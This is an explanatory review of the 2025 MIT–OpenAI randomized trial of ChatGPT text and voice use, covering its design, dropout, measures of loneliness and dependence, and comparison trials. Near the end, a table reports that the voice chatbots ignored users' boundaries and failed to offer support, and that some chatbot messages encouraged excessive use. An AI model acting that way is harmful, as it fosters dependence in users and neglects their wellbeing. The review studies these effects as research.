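# The 2025 MIT–OpenAI randomized trial of chatbot use: design, measures and analysis

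## What the trial asked, who ran it and who took part

The 2025 MIT–OpenAI trial was a four-week randomized experiment on how daily use of ChatGPT affects loneliness and social life. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab ran it with colleagues from OpenAI, and 981 adults in the United States finished it. Each participant used one form of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) for one type of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal). The researchers measured loneliness, socialization with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive or harmful use. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*.

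A disagreement in earlier research motivated the trial. A chatbot that is available at any hour might relieve loneliness, or it might take up time and attention that would otherwise go to other people. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) supports the hopeful view with experiments that included a week of daily conversations. Later studies have not settled the question. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) followed people for 21 days and found no significant effect on loneliness. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) had people give up AI assistants for a time and found that they were better off socially without them.

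Part of the difficulty is that lonely people may seek out chatbots. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year without assigning their chatbot use. People who increased their use of social chatbots later reported more emotional isolation on a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use had no significant effect on connection.

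Researchers usually address this problem by assigning chatbots to participants at random. The groups then start out alike on average, both in loneliness and in everything nobody measured. If they differ at the end by more than chance would produce, the chatbot is the likely cause.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper by the same eleven researchers, reports the trial alongside an automated analysis of over 3 million ordinary ChatGPT conversations and a survey of more than 4,000 users. It leaves the full description of the trial to Fang and colleagues, and adds an analysis of the text and audio of the trial's 31,857 conversations.

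In a preliminary set of 398,707 ordinary conversations from late 2024, Phang and colleagues found that most of the emotional cues they measured appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. MIT Media Lab's post on the joint project, *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, reports that in the trial, which assigned people to voice or text at random, text users showed more of these cues than voice users. The comparison is rough because the first result is based on counts of conversations and the second on averages over messages. But it fits the idea that people in an emotional frame of mind choose voice, rather than voice making them emotional.

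### The design and the two questions

The trial randomly assigned each participant to one of three modalities, or forms of the chatbot, and one of three tasks, or types of conversation. This 3 × 3 factorial design produced nine combinations, called conditions.

The design uses one sample of 981 people for two comparisons that could each have been a separate trial. A participant who talks to the neutral voice about personal matters, for example, counts in both the comparison of modalities and the comparison of tasks. Each modality has about 327 participants, and so does each task. The design also allows a check on whether the effect of a modality depends on the task, but this check is much weaker because it relies on single conditions of about 109 people. Other things being equal, the standard error for a difference between two groups is inversely proportional to the square root of their size,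 so it is about 1.7 times (the square root of 3) as large for two single conditions as for two whole modalities.

Fang and colleagues preregistered the study on AsPredicted, a website where researchers file a dated plan, under number 197755. Preregistration guards against a familiar temptation, which is to look through the data for whatever came out significant and then present it as the thing one had meant to test. The plan had two questions:

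- Do people who use the engaging voice end up with different levels of loneliness, socialization, emotional dependence and problematic use than people who use text or the neutral voice?
- Do people who have personal conversations end up with different levels of the same four outcomes than people who have non-personal or open-ended ones?

Both are open questions. Fang and colleagues mention preregistered research questions and hypotheses in the methods section of the March version, but the list in their appendix does not predict a direction for any outcome. This is defensible given how much earlier studies disagreed, but it means the preregistration constrains the interpretation of the results less than a firm prediction would have. The researchers could have answered the first question by finding that the engaging voice made people either more or less lonely, and neither result would have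 contradicted a prediction. Each question also covers four outcomes, so a difference could appear in at least eight places.

Both questions compare one way of using ChatGPT with another. They don't cover whether people would have been better off with no chatbot at all, so they are narrower than the dispute that prompted them.

### The roles of MIT and OpenAI

Seven of the eleven authors, including the first author, Cathy Mengying Fang, are from the Media Lab, and four are from OpenAI. The companion paper lists the OpenAI staff as primary authors and the MIT researchers as contributors. The trial ran under joint ethics approval. Participants used ChatGPT accounts supplied for the study rather than their own, and OpenAI removed personal data from the conversations before passing them to MIT.

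OpenAI made the product under test, so it had an interest in the results. It also handled the raw conversations first and supplied some of the authors. Outsiders probably could not have run the trial alone, because it required control over how the chatbot spoke and access to what people said to it. The outcomes came from questionnaires that participants filled in, so OpenAI's handling of the conversations would not have altered them.

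### Two versions, two headline results

Fang and colleagues posted the paper on 21 March 2025 and a revised version on 2 October 2025. Both versions cover the same 981 people, but the analysis changed, and so did the main result. In the March version, the type of conversation mattered, and voice chatbots at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, though this advantage faded at high levels of use. MIT Media Lab summarized the voice result as better well-being with brief use and worse with prolonged daily use. The October version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Both versions link heavier use, which participants chose for themselves, to worse outcomes.

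### From 2,539 people to 981

Fang and colleagues recruited through CloudResearch, a company that connects researchers with paid online participants, and paid $100 for the four weeks. They enrolled 2,539 people and divided them evenly among the nine conditions, about 282 in each. Of these, 981 (39%) finished and entered the analysis, an average of about 109 per condition. The March version does not give the number of completers in each condition.

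The 981 completers had a mean age of 39.9, and 51.8% were female. Most were new to the kinds of use that cause concern. 69.6% had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, and 71.5% (646 of the 903 who answered the question) had never used a companion chatbot, a product built to act as a friend or partner. The trial is therefore mainly about ordinary adults whom researchers paid to use a chatbot every day, and we can learn less from it about people who already treat a chatbot as a companion. That matters because Phang and colleagues found that a small number of users account for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, and a sample recruited this way will probably contain few of them.

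Some of the missing 1,558 people stopped of their own accord. The researchers also had five rules for removing participants. They excluded anyone who:

- missed three days in a row;
- averaged fewer than 10 messages per session;
- returned surveys after the 72-hour limit;
- left the assigned modality, for example by typing when the assignment was to talk;
- filled in the daily surveys while chatting little or not at all.

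In the companion paper, Phang and colleagues give a different usage requirement of at least 10 conversations in the assigned modality over the whole study. A person who held 28 conversations of six messages each would meet this requirement but not the first one.

These five rules all depend on what people did after assignment. Randomization makes the groups comparable at the moment of assignment, but removing people later can make them less so. The rules are still understandable, since a participant who never opens the chatbot can provide little evidence about its effects.

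Suppose that researchers assign 100 people to text and 100 to voice, that everyone starts with a loneliness score of 2, and that the chatbot has no effect. Over the month, for unrelated reasons, half of each group rise to 2.5 and half fall to 1.5. If everyone stays, both groups average 2, and the researchers correctly find no effect. But if 30 of the 50 people in the voice group who are becoming lonelier quit because they find it too hard to talk aloud to a machine, the remaining 70 average (20 × 2.5 + 50 × 1.5) / 70, or about 1.79. Voice then appears to have lowered loneliness by 0.21 points, even though it had no effect. Adjusting for starting scores would not correct the error, because everyone started at 2.

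If the same 30 people had quit the text group as well, both groups would average 1.79 and the comparison would survive, though it would describe only the sort of person who stays. This is why researchers usually report dropout separately for each group. Equal rates are no guarantee, since different kinds of people may leave each group, but unequal rates are a warning. Other trials in this area do report them:

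| Trial | Assigned | Finished | Dropout by group | Treatment of missing people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, March version | 2,539 | 981 (39%) | Not reported | Completers only |
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, one-week experiment | 826 | 676 (82%) | Chatbot 23%, control 14% | Check for uneven dropout |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 183 | 155 (85%) | Chatbot 13%, control 17% | Completers only, as preregistered |
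| *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* | 625 | 500 (80%) | Deactivation 14%, control 26% | Model using incomplete records |

The usual safeguard is an intention-to-treat analysis, which includes everyone in the group to which they were randomly assigned, whether or not they complied. People who drop out leave no final score, so the analysis requires an assumption about the missing data. The deactivation researchers used full-information maximum likelihood, a method that uses whatever data each person provided. It assumes that, once those data are taken into account, the chance of an answer being missing does not depend on what the answer would have been. Fang and colleagues report no intention-to-treat analysis in the March version, whose tables cover only the 981 people who completed the trial. The October abstract gives the same sample of 981 and mentions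 neither an intention-to-treat analysis nor dropout by condition.

Dropout may have been fairly even across the nine conditions of the MIT–OpenAI trial, because all of them involved daily chatting. In the one-week companion experiment, more people left the chatbot group than the control group, which is unsurprising because the chatbot group spent 19.8 minutes a day on the study and the control group 1.4. No condition in the MIT–OpenAI trial was nearly as light as answering a few questions. Still, talking aloud requires privacy that typing does not, and some people will not want to discuss personal matters every day. The 10-message minimum may also be harder to meet in some conditions than others, because ten spoken turns and ten typed ones take different amounts of effort. It is also hard to predict which conditions would lose more people. In the deactivation trial, the control group lost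 more people even though it had to give up AI assistants for only one day.

The trial measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4. If the missing 61% of participants could have ended anywhere on that scale, the true average for everyone assigned could lie anywhere in a band 1.8 points wide (0.61 × 3). Such extremes are unlikely, but the differences in dispute between the March and October versions are far smaller than that band. Selective dropout could have produced some of the differences in the March version or hidden a real one in the October version.

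## The nine conditions and what they can be compared with

Before the first conversation, each participant completed a survey, downloaded the ChatGPT app and signed in to an account that the researchers had set up for one of the nine conditions. From then on, Fang and colleagues emailed participants a short survey each day that contained the day's instructions.

On day 8, participants in the condition that combined the neutral voice with non-personal conversation saw the survey prompt "Let's discuss how historical events shaped modern technology." Each participant opened the app, read the prompt aloud to ChatGPT, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and talked with it for at least five minutes. They then returned to the survey, where the button for the next page appeared only after five minutes. They also rated their emotional state in the survey before and after the conversation. Participants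 in the text and open-ended condition followed the same routine, but typed and chose their own topic.

The timer ran on the survey page, so participants could wait out the five minutes without talking to the chatbot. They could also use their study accounts as much as they liked outside the daily task, but few did so heavily. Phang and colleagues observed that most participants mainly aimed to reach the minimum, and estimated average use was 5.32 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the four weeks.

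Before the trial, 47.2% of the participants who completed it were already using ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week, and participants could still use other chatbots outside the study. For perhaps half the sample, the assigned condition may have added only a few minutes a day to an existing habit.

### Three forms of the chatbot

The text group used ChatGPT as it normally behaves. Both voice groups used Advanced Voice Mode, OpenAI's product for spoken conversation, in which a single model takes in and produces audio. The researchers added a short description of a personality to the end of the mode's default instructions.

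| | Text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | ChatGPT in writing | Advanced Voice Mode | Advanced Voice Mode |
| Added personality | None | "formal, composed, and efficient" | "delightful, spirited, and captivating" |
| Response to the user's emotions | Default | Stay neutral whatever the user feels | Reflect them when it feels right |
| Speaker | None | Ember or Sol | Ember or Sol |
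| Access to the other form | Voice switched off | Typing still possible | Typing still possible |

Ember sounds male and Sol sounds female. The researchers assigned the two speakers at random and in equal numbers within each voice group, and participants could not switch between them. The speaker's apparent gender therefore should not explain a difference between the neutral and engaging voices.

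Engaging voice against neutral voice is the cleanest comparison of modalities, because the two groups used the same product with the same speakers and only the added instruction differed. Any difference between the groups at the end of the month would therefore be due to the instruction, unless dropout caused it.

If loneliness differed between the engaging and neutral voice conditions, it would be harder to say which part of the instructions was responsible. The engaging version told the chatbot to express its feelings openly and to build empathy and connection. The neutral version asked for clear, concise and informative answers and a professional distance. These instructions affect what the chatbot says as well as how it sounds. If a user mentions sleeping badly, the engaging chatbot might use a warm tone to sympathize and ask what happened, while the neutral one might use a flat tone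 to list three ways to sleep better. A difference in loneliness could come from the sympathy, the question, the missing list or the sound of the voice. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend that future studies separate voice quality from spoken content. One way would be to have both voices read the same words.

The trial also had no group using Advanced Voice Mode with its default personality. Phang and colleagues describe the engaging voice as more engaging than the default and the neutral voice as more distant than the default. If the engaging group did better than the neutral group, the engaging voice's warmth might have helped, or the neutral voice's coldness might have hurt. A default-voice group would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

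Participants could also partly undo the manipulation. Both text and voice had ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries information between conversations, and custom instructions, which let users specify how ChatGPT should respond. Someone who disliked the formal voice could have asked it to be friendlier. Phang and colleagues say that if they repeated the study, they would consider either requiring or forbidding participants to personalize the chatbot.

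Comparisons between text and voice are much harder to interpret because the conditions differ in three ways. Text users type rather than speak, use a different product, and get a chatbot with its default personality rather than an added one. If text users ended up lonelier than engaging-voice users, any of these differences could be the cause.

A cleaner design would have given the same two personalities to a typed chatbot. The researchers could then have compared typing with speech for the same personality, and the two personalities within each form. This would have required four groups rather than three, and so either more participants or fewer people in each group.

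The existing groups allow a partial check on whether personality explains the differences between voice and text. The two added instructions push the chatbot's personality in opposite directions from the default. If both voice groups differ from the text group in the same direction, as the March version reports for loneliness, personality alone is an unlikely explanation. Something the two voices share is a more likely one, though it could be the product rather than speech itself.

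Five minutes of typing also differs from five minutes of talking. Fang and colleagues point out that a text user may put several questions into one message, while a voice user may ask them one at a time. They add that typing is more discreet, so text users may have chatted in public places where voice users would not. The researchers cannot check this because they did not record where or at what time of day people used the chatbot.

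Finally, text users had no voice option, but voice users could still type because of technical constraints. The exclusion rules limited this, but a voice user could have met the companion paper's minimum of 10 conversations while typing in 18 of the 28 daily sessions. If many did, the voice groups' experience would have been closer to the text group's, and any real difference between typing and talking would look smaller than it is.

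### Three types of conversation

In the open-ended task, the survey asked participants to start by discussing any topic. In the other two tasks it gave a new prompt each day and asked participants to begin by repeating it to the chatbot.

The personal prompts resemble what someone might say to a companion chatbot. One was "Help me reflect on what I am most grateful for in my life," and another was about reflecting on a most treasured memory. The non-personal prompts resemble requests to a general assistant. Participants asked for help with the plot of a blockbuster movie on day 1, for ideas to reduce waste at home on day 2, and for help explaining inflation to a child on day 11.

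Some of the 28 non-personal prompts involve personal situations. On day 6 the participant practices declining an invitation politely, and on day 7 asks whether to confront a neighbor who has been loud at night. On day 20 the chatbot plays a colleague who keeps missing deadlines. A participant with a noisy neighbor or a difficult colleague could easily have had a personal conversation on those days.

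Some of the non-personal prompts could directly affect socialization, one of the outcomes the trial measured. These include planning a dinner party for ten people, finding icebreaker questions for group meetings and thinking up ideas for an office party. The effect of a few prompts out of 28 is probably small, but treating the non-personal task as a neutral baseline for measuring the effect of personal conversation would be a mistake.

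The personal and non-personal tasks are the better-matched comparison because they differed only in their lists of prompts. Both groups received a prompt every day, repeated it to the chatbot, and had the same written instructions, which asked for a "reflective conversation" even when the subject was gardening or used cars.

The instructions also told both groups that they were free to change the topic, so the researchers controlled only how each conversation opened. Phang and colleagues used language models to sort the conversations by topic and found that the prompted groups largely followed their prompts. Emotional support and small talk were common in the personal group, and explanations and brainstorming were common in the non-personal group, but both groups often asked for advice.

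The open-ended and prompted groups differed in choice of topic as well as subject matter. People in the open-ended group chose their own topics, which takes some effort but let them pick something they cared about. People in the prompted groups sometimes had to begin with a subject that did not interest them. Phang and colleagues list this as a limitation of the trial and expect such restrictions to reduce emotional use of the chatbot, since most such use is probably voluntary. If the personal and open-ended groups ended up with different levels of dependence, the reason could be the personal subject matter or the lack of choice. The open-ended group will also have had some personal conversations, since nothing ruled them out.

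The main regressions in the March version compare each voice with text and each prompted task with open-ended conversation. The engaging and neutral voices are better matched with each other, as are the personal and non-personal tasks, but readers have to work out those comparisons from the differences between the reported results.

### Every group used a chatbot

Fang and colleagues call the text modality and the open-ended task "controls". Control groups in medical trials often receive a placebo or no treatment, but participants in these conditions also used ChatGPT every day. The trial therefore cannot show the effect of using a chatbot compared with not using one, which is the largest limit on what can be concluded from it.

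The March version reports that, across the whole sample, loneliness and socialization both fell slightly over the four weeks. These changes do not establish that ChatGPT made people less lonely or less sociable. Fang and colleagues caution that holidays or the season could have caused both. Filling in weekly questionnaires about friends and family might also have changed participants' answers.

To see why a no-chatbot group matters, suppose that average loneliness falls by 0.05 points in all nine conditions and that there is a tenth group that used no chatbot.

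- If the tenth group also fell by 0.05, the chatbot had no effect.
- If the tenth group did not change, the chatbot reduced loneliness by 0.05.
- If the tenth group fell by 0.10, the chatbot left people 0.05 points lonelier than they would otherwise have been.

The nine conditions look the same in all three cases. The effect of the chatbot is the change among users minus the change among non-users, and the trial measured only the change among users.

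The trial had no group without a chatbot, which also limits what can be concluded from the null result in the October version. We would expect the same result if chatbots had no effect on loneliness, or if every form of ChatGPT made people lonelier, or less lonely, by the same amount. Phang and colleagues list a group without a chatbot among the things they would add if they ran the trial again.

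### What other comparison groups reveal

Other researchers have since run trials with comparison groups of this kind, though with different products and different people.

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton University gave their control group another solitary activity. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, they assigned 183 people either to chat by text with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play online word games such as Wordle. Both groups were asked to do this for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days and to upload time-stamped screenshots as proof. Both averaged about 6.6 days a week.

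Word games are a sensible control because they involve words, a screen and a daily routine, but no conversation. A difference between the groups would therefore suggest that conversation had an effect. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant difference in loneliness or in social health, a broader measure of belonging and satisfaction with one's relationships. The chatbot group did report a stronger desire for company and support on day 7 (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and day 14 (1.94 against 1.49), but not on day 21.

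These null results are evidence against a dramatic effect of Replika over three weeks, but the trial could easily have missed a modest one. The analysis covered 78 people in the chatbot group and 77 in the control group. A simple comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.45 standard deviations, which would be a large effect for ten minutes of chatting a day.

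The Replika study also differs from the MIT–OpenAI trial in its chatbot, procedure and question. Replika is built for companionship, whereas ChatGPT is a general assistant, even with an engaging voice. The Replika users typed and received no prompts, and their minimum daily use was twice as long. The study tested whether a companion chatbot changes people's social lives compared with another pastime, a comparison the MIT–OpenAI trial did not make for any form of ChatGPT.

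A trial led by Dora Zhao of Stanford University took the opposite approach and had existing users stop using AI. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* covers 625 people in the United States who had used ChatGPT for at least a month and spent at least 15 minutes a day on it. The researchers randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI web addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Among those who completed the final survey, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the one-day group complied fully.

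Loneliness fell 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). In the MIT–OpenAI trial, starting loneliness scores had a standard deviation of 0.77 points, so the same relative shift would be about 0.08 points on its 1-to-4 scale. The 14-day group also reported interacting in person more often. Two weeks after the restriction ended, the difference in loneliness remained among the 442 people who answered the follow-up survey (β = −0.16, p = 0.02).

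Of the three trials, this one provides the most direct evidence that ordinary AI use may make people slightly lonelier, but the evidence isn't strong. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be close to zero. The researchers chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.3, three times the one they found. Participants also knew that they had given up AI and may have expected to feel better for it. The one-day group gave something up too, which reduces this problem but probably does not remove it. Those in the 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus for complying, against $5.71 in the one-day group, and the money or the sense of achievement may have improved their answers a little.

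Even if the result is right, we can't simply reverse it to estimate what the MIT–OpenAI trial would have found with a no-chatbot group. Zhao and colleagues took away all of participants' AI assistants, which 84.4% of them used most often for productivity. Some participants said they turned to friends, relatives or colleagues with questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. The MIT–OpenAI trial instead added a short daily conversation, often on a subject the researchers had chosen. Such a conversation, for example five minutes about gratitude, is unlikely to replace a question to a colleague.

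The two trials also differ in whom they studied. Zhao and colleagues argue that experiments that introduce people to AI, like the MIT–OpenAI trial, can only study new adopters. They found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. The MIT–OpenAI participants were only partly new adopters, since most were new to voice mode but about half already used ChatGPT regularly by text. A no-chatbot group drawn from the same people would have had to stop using their own accounts too, or the comparison would have measured only the effect of a few extra minutes a day.

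## How loneliness, dependence and use were measured

Fang and colleagues measured the trial's four outcomes with short questionnaires that participants filled in every week. For each outcome, they averaged a participant's answers into a single score.

| Outcome | Scale | Items | Range | A higher score means | First measured | Starting mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale (ULS-8) | 8 | 1–4 | More lonely | Before the study | 2.22 (0.77) |
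| Socialization | Lubben Social Network Scale (LSNS-6) | 6 | 0–5 | More social contact and support | Before the study | 3.23 (0.92) |
| Emotional dependence | "Craving" part of the Affective Dependence Scale (ADS-9) | 5 | 1–5 | More dependent | After one week | 1.45 (0.73) |
| Problematic use | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (PCUS) | 11 | 1–5 | More compulsive or harmful use | After one week | 1.20 (0.35) |

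The March version gives the range for problematic use as 1 to 5 in most places but as 1 to 4 beside the starting mean. The listed answer options run from 1 to 5.

### The four scales

On the loneliness scale, participants rate how often statements such as "I lack companionship" apply to them, from 1 (never) to 4 (often). Two of the eight statements, about being outgoing and being able to find company, describe the opposite of loneliness, so the researchers reverse those answers by subtracting them from 5.

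Suppose a participant, Dana, answers the six direct statements with 3, 2, 1, 3, 2 and 3, for a total of 14. The other two statements are reverse-scored, so Dana's 2 for being outgoing ("rarely") becomes 3, and the 4 for being able to find company ("often") becomes 1. That brings the total to 18, which divided by eight is 2.25, close to the average at the start of the trial. Without the reversal Dana would score 2.5, because being able to find company would have counted as loneliness.

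If a participant changes one answer by one step, their score changes by 0.125 points. In the March version, the difference in loneliness between the neutral voice and text is 0.04 points, equivalent to about one in three neutral-voice users changing one answer by one step. Some answers probably can't change much in a month, such as how outgoing someone is, which is closer to a personality trait than a passing state.

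The socialization scale has three questions about relatives and the same three about friends. One is how many friends the participant could comfortably confide in about something private. Answers run from 0 (none) to 5 (nine or more). Fang and colleagues included the scale to find out whether chatbots displace contact with real people, but it measures this only crudely. Only two of the six questions concern recent contact, and their scores depend on the number of people rather than the time spent with them. Someone who gives up a weekly dinner with a friend but still messages that friend would get the same score. Online friends also count. The other four questions concern how many people the participant trusts or could call on, which five minutes a day with a chatbot is unlikely to change within four weeks.

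To measure emotional dependence, the researchers took five items from a scale about dependence on other people and replaced the person with "the chatbot". One reworded item is "Honestly, I always need the chatbot to be available." Participants answered from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Some of the reworded items are odd, such as one about feeling empty when the chatbot "distances" itself. This is a natural way to feel about a partner, but it is hard to know what participants would take it to mean for ChatGPT. A few participants may also have agreed with the item about availability because their $100 depended on using the chatbot daily.

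The problematic use scale needed the least adaptation because its developers had written it about ChatGPT. Its statements cover problems such as losing sleep, neglecting tasks and failing to cut down. One statement is "I progressively spend more time on the chatbot."

Participants also completed exploratory questionnaires, including ones on their trust in the chatbot, their attachment to other people, and how much they saw the chatbot as a friend (social attraction).

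### What the original validation studies establish

Fang and colleagues describe all four scales as validated, but a scale is always validated for a particular use. The validation applies more clearly to the loneliness and socialization scales than to the other two, because the trial used them for their original subject, people's relationships with other people. However, the study the researchers cite for the socialization scale covered older adults in three European populations, while the average participant in the trial was about 40 and lived in the United States.

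The dependence scale is the weakest of the measures. Sirvent-Ruiz (2022) tested the original nine-item version on 762 people: 212 with emotional dependence, 272 with an addiction but no emotional dependence, and 278 from the general population. In all three samples, the items fell into two groups, craving and submission. Scores also agreed well with a longer questionnaire on dependence in relationships.

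This is good evidence that the craving items belong together when they are about a person, but it does not establish that they measure the same thing when they are about software. The original scale is closely tied to couples. In *Sensitivity, self-esteem, and affective dependence*, 100 adolescents and young adults were given it, and those who had never had a relationship were told to imagine one.

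Comparing scores across conditions also requires the reworded items to mean the same thing in each condition. The neutral voice was instructed to keep a professional distance, so the item about the chatbot distancing itself might have meant something different to its users than to users of the engaging voice. If so, the two groups' scores could differ even if they were equally dependent.

Later work provides some support for the measure. In *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reworded the same craving items for AI and gave them to 1,589 Chinese adolescents. The five items were highly consistent with each other (Cronbach's α = 0.946, where 1 is the maximum) and formed a single scale. Scores correlated only weakly with a measure of addiction to short videos (r = 0.22), so the scale was not just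 measuring a general tendency to overuse screens. But Yang and colleagues call this support preliminary. They also revised the more romantic wording and tested the items on adolescents first, so their results apply only partly to Fang and colleagues' version.

Ali (2025) argues that scales adapted from the symptoms of behavioral addiction miss what is distinctive about people's relationships with language models, and offers a new 12-item questionnaire instead. Wei, Chueng and Liu (2026), in *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence*, built a five-item scale for emotional dependence on chatbots and tested it on 5,855 people. Both scales appeared after the trial began.

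The *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish* (2026) found that all 11 items form a single scale in a sample of 301 adults. This supports averaging the items but does not establish what score would indicate real harm.

### The first measurement of dependence came after a week of use

Participants reported their loneliness and socialization before the study and then weekly, for a total of five measurements. They answered the questions on dependence and problematic use only from the end of week one, for a total of four. Fang and colleagues say they wanted these two baselines to reflect some use of the assigned chatbot. This makes sense because people can hardly judge how much they would miss a chatbot before they have used one.

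These two scores are not true baselines because they were measured at the end of week one, when participants had already spent seven days in their assigned condition. The main models adjust for the first score, which roughly means comparing people whose first scores were the same. If a condition had already changed that score, the adjustment removes part of the condition's effect.

Suppose that the engaging voice raises dependence by 0.3 points in the first week and that the increase lasts. Text users score 1.4 both after week one and at the end, while engaging-voice users score 1.7 both times. In the March version, each extra point on the first measurement predicts about 0.76 points on the last. Adjusting for the first measurement as if it were a starting point therefore removes 0.76 × 0.3, or about 0.23 points, from the final difference, leaving an estimated effect of about 0.07 points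 instead of the true 0.3.

If the increase partly fades, the result can change sign. For example, if engaging-voice users drop to 1.5 by week four, they are still 0.1 points more dependent than text users, but the adjusted difference is 0.1 − 0.23 = −0.13, so the engaging voice appears to have *reduced* dependence. The March version reports an adjusted difference of −0.11 between the engaging voice and text. That may well be a real reduction, but an early rise that partly wore off would produce a similar number. Comparing the conditions at the end of week one, without adjustment, would help distinguish these two explanations.

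### Scores near the bottom of the scale

Average scores for loneliness and socialization started near the middle of their ranges, so both had room to rise or fall. Average scores for dependence and problematic use started close to the minimum of 1. For example, a participant who answered 1 (full disagreement) to nine of the eleven statements about problematic use and 2 to the other two would score 1.18, almost exactly the starting average.

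Someone who already scores 1 cannot go lower, so a chatbot that made such people less dependent would appear to have no effect. Small increases are also easy to miss because many of the statements are extreme. A person who has grown mildly fond of a chatbot will still disagree that losing it would be unbearable.

Averages near the bottom of a scale can also depend heavily on a few people. If one participant in twenty rose by a full point on problematic use and nobody else changed, the average would rise by 0.05, which is more than the differences between voice and text in the March version for that outcome (0.03 and 0.04). A small average difference could therefore reflect a slight change in many people or a large change in very few, and the second would be more worrying.

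### Estimating minutes from messages

The researchers also wanted to know how long each participant spent with the chatbot. For voice they could have added up the lengths of the audio clips. Typed conversations have no such record, so they estimated duration from the times of the messages. Phang and colleagues give the rule:

- If the next message comes within one minute, the time between the two messages counts as use.
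- Otherwise, the message counts as 15 seconds.

Suppose messages in a typed conversation appear at 0:00, 0:20, 0:50, 3:00 and 3:30, and the user spends the long gap composing a question. The gaps of 20, 30 and 30 seconds count in full. The 130-second gap counts as 15 seconds, and so does the last message. The estimate is 110 seconds, but the conversation took at least 210.

The March version mentions heuristics for estimating conversation length only for text, but Phang and colleagues explain that they applied the same rule to every modality for consistency. Its estimates broadly tracked the actual length of the voice conversations but tended to be too low. The researchers expect the underestimate to be larger for text because typed messages tend to be longer.

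| Group | Average minutes per day |
|---|---|
| All participants | 5.32 |
| Text | 4.35 |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 |
| Open-ended conversation | 6.02 |
| Personal conversation | 5.12 |
| Non-personal conversation | 4.92 |

Participants averaged between 1.01 and 27.65 minutes of use a day. Most were near the lower end, with a long tail of heavier users. The most common condition among the top tenth of users was the engaging voice with open-ended conversation.

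The text average is below the required five minutes. Some text users may have stopped early and waited for the survey's timer to run out. But even if everyone complied, the rule could produce the same figure by discarding the time they spent reading and composing. The gap between text and voice, though statistically significant, is therefore weak evidence that people spent longer talking than typing.

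The other comparisons are more reliable. The same measurement problem affects both the engaging and neutral voices, so the extra 0.6 minutes with the engaging voice is probably real. The three tasks can also be compared because each includes a similar mix of modalities. People talked for longer when they could choose the subject, but the difference between personal and non-personal conversations was not statistically significant (p = 0.57).

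### Labelling conversations with a language model

The questionnaires did not measure what happened in the conversations, and the more than 300,000 messages were too many to read. The researchers therefore used GPT-4o, which also powered the chatbot, to label them in three ways.

One set of 25 labels covers emotional cues. The model first checks whether a whole conversation touches on any of five broad themes, such as loneliness or vulnerability. If it does, the model checks individual messages for narrower cues, such as the user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. If it does not, the related narrower labels count as absent. For self-disclosure, the model rates from 1 to 3 how much personal information, thought and feeling each message contains, using criteria that psychologists wrote for human judges. Another 18 labels cover supportive and socially improper behavior by the chatbot.

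The results were not what one might expect from the names of the conditions. Text users disclosed more about themselves than voice users did. The engaging voice drew out more personal information and thoughts than the neutral voice, but about the same amount of feeling. The chatbot's own behavior also differed, as these averages from the March version show:

| Share of chatbot messages labelled as | Text | Engaging voice | Neutral voice |
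|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic | 47% | 43% | 29% |
| Reminding the user of the value of human connection | 23% | 15% | 12% |
| Suggesting social activities | 15% | 11% | 8% |
| Failing to offer support | 3% | 8% | 13% |
| Ignoring the user's boundaries | 3% | 14% | 12% |
| Encouraging excessive use | 0.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |

The gap in empathy between the two voices is good evidence that the added instructions worked. Separate software that rates emotion in speech also rated the engaging voice as happier. Surprisingly, text, which was meant to be the control, was the warmest of the three chatbots by this measure, and it most often suggested that users see other people. Any difference in scores between voice and text users therefore can't be explained by voice being the more emotional experience.

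In Fang and colleagues' own figures, the engaging voice has higher rates of neglecting boundaries and encouraging over-reliance than the neutral voice. But they describe the neutral voice as more prone to both, and suggest that this may explain some of its worse results.

Phang and colleagues checked each emotional-cue label against a small internal set of examples, and they accept that the model sometimes gets individual cases wrong. On average, though, the labels seem to reflect real differences between users. Among about 400 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode who were not in the trial, those who called ChatGPT a friend in a survey had emotional cues in a larger share of their conversations. In the trial, people who were lonelier at the start also showed more cues.

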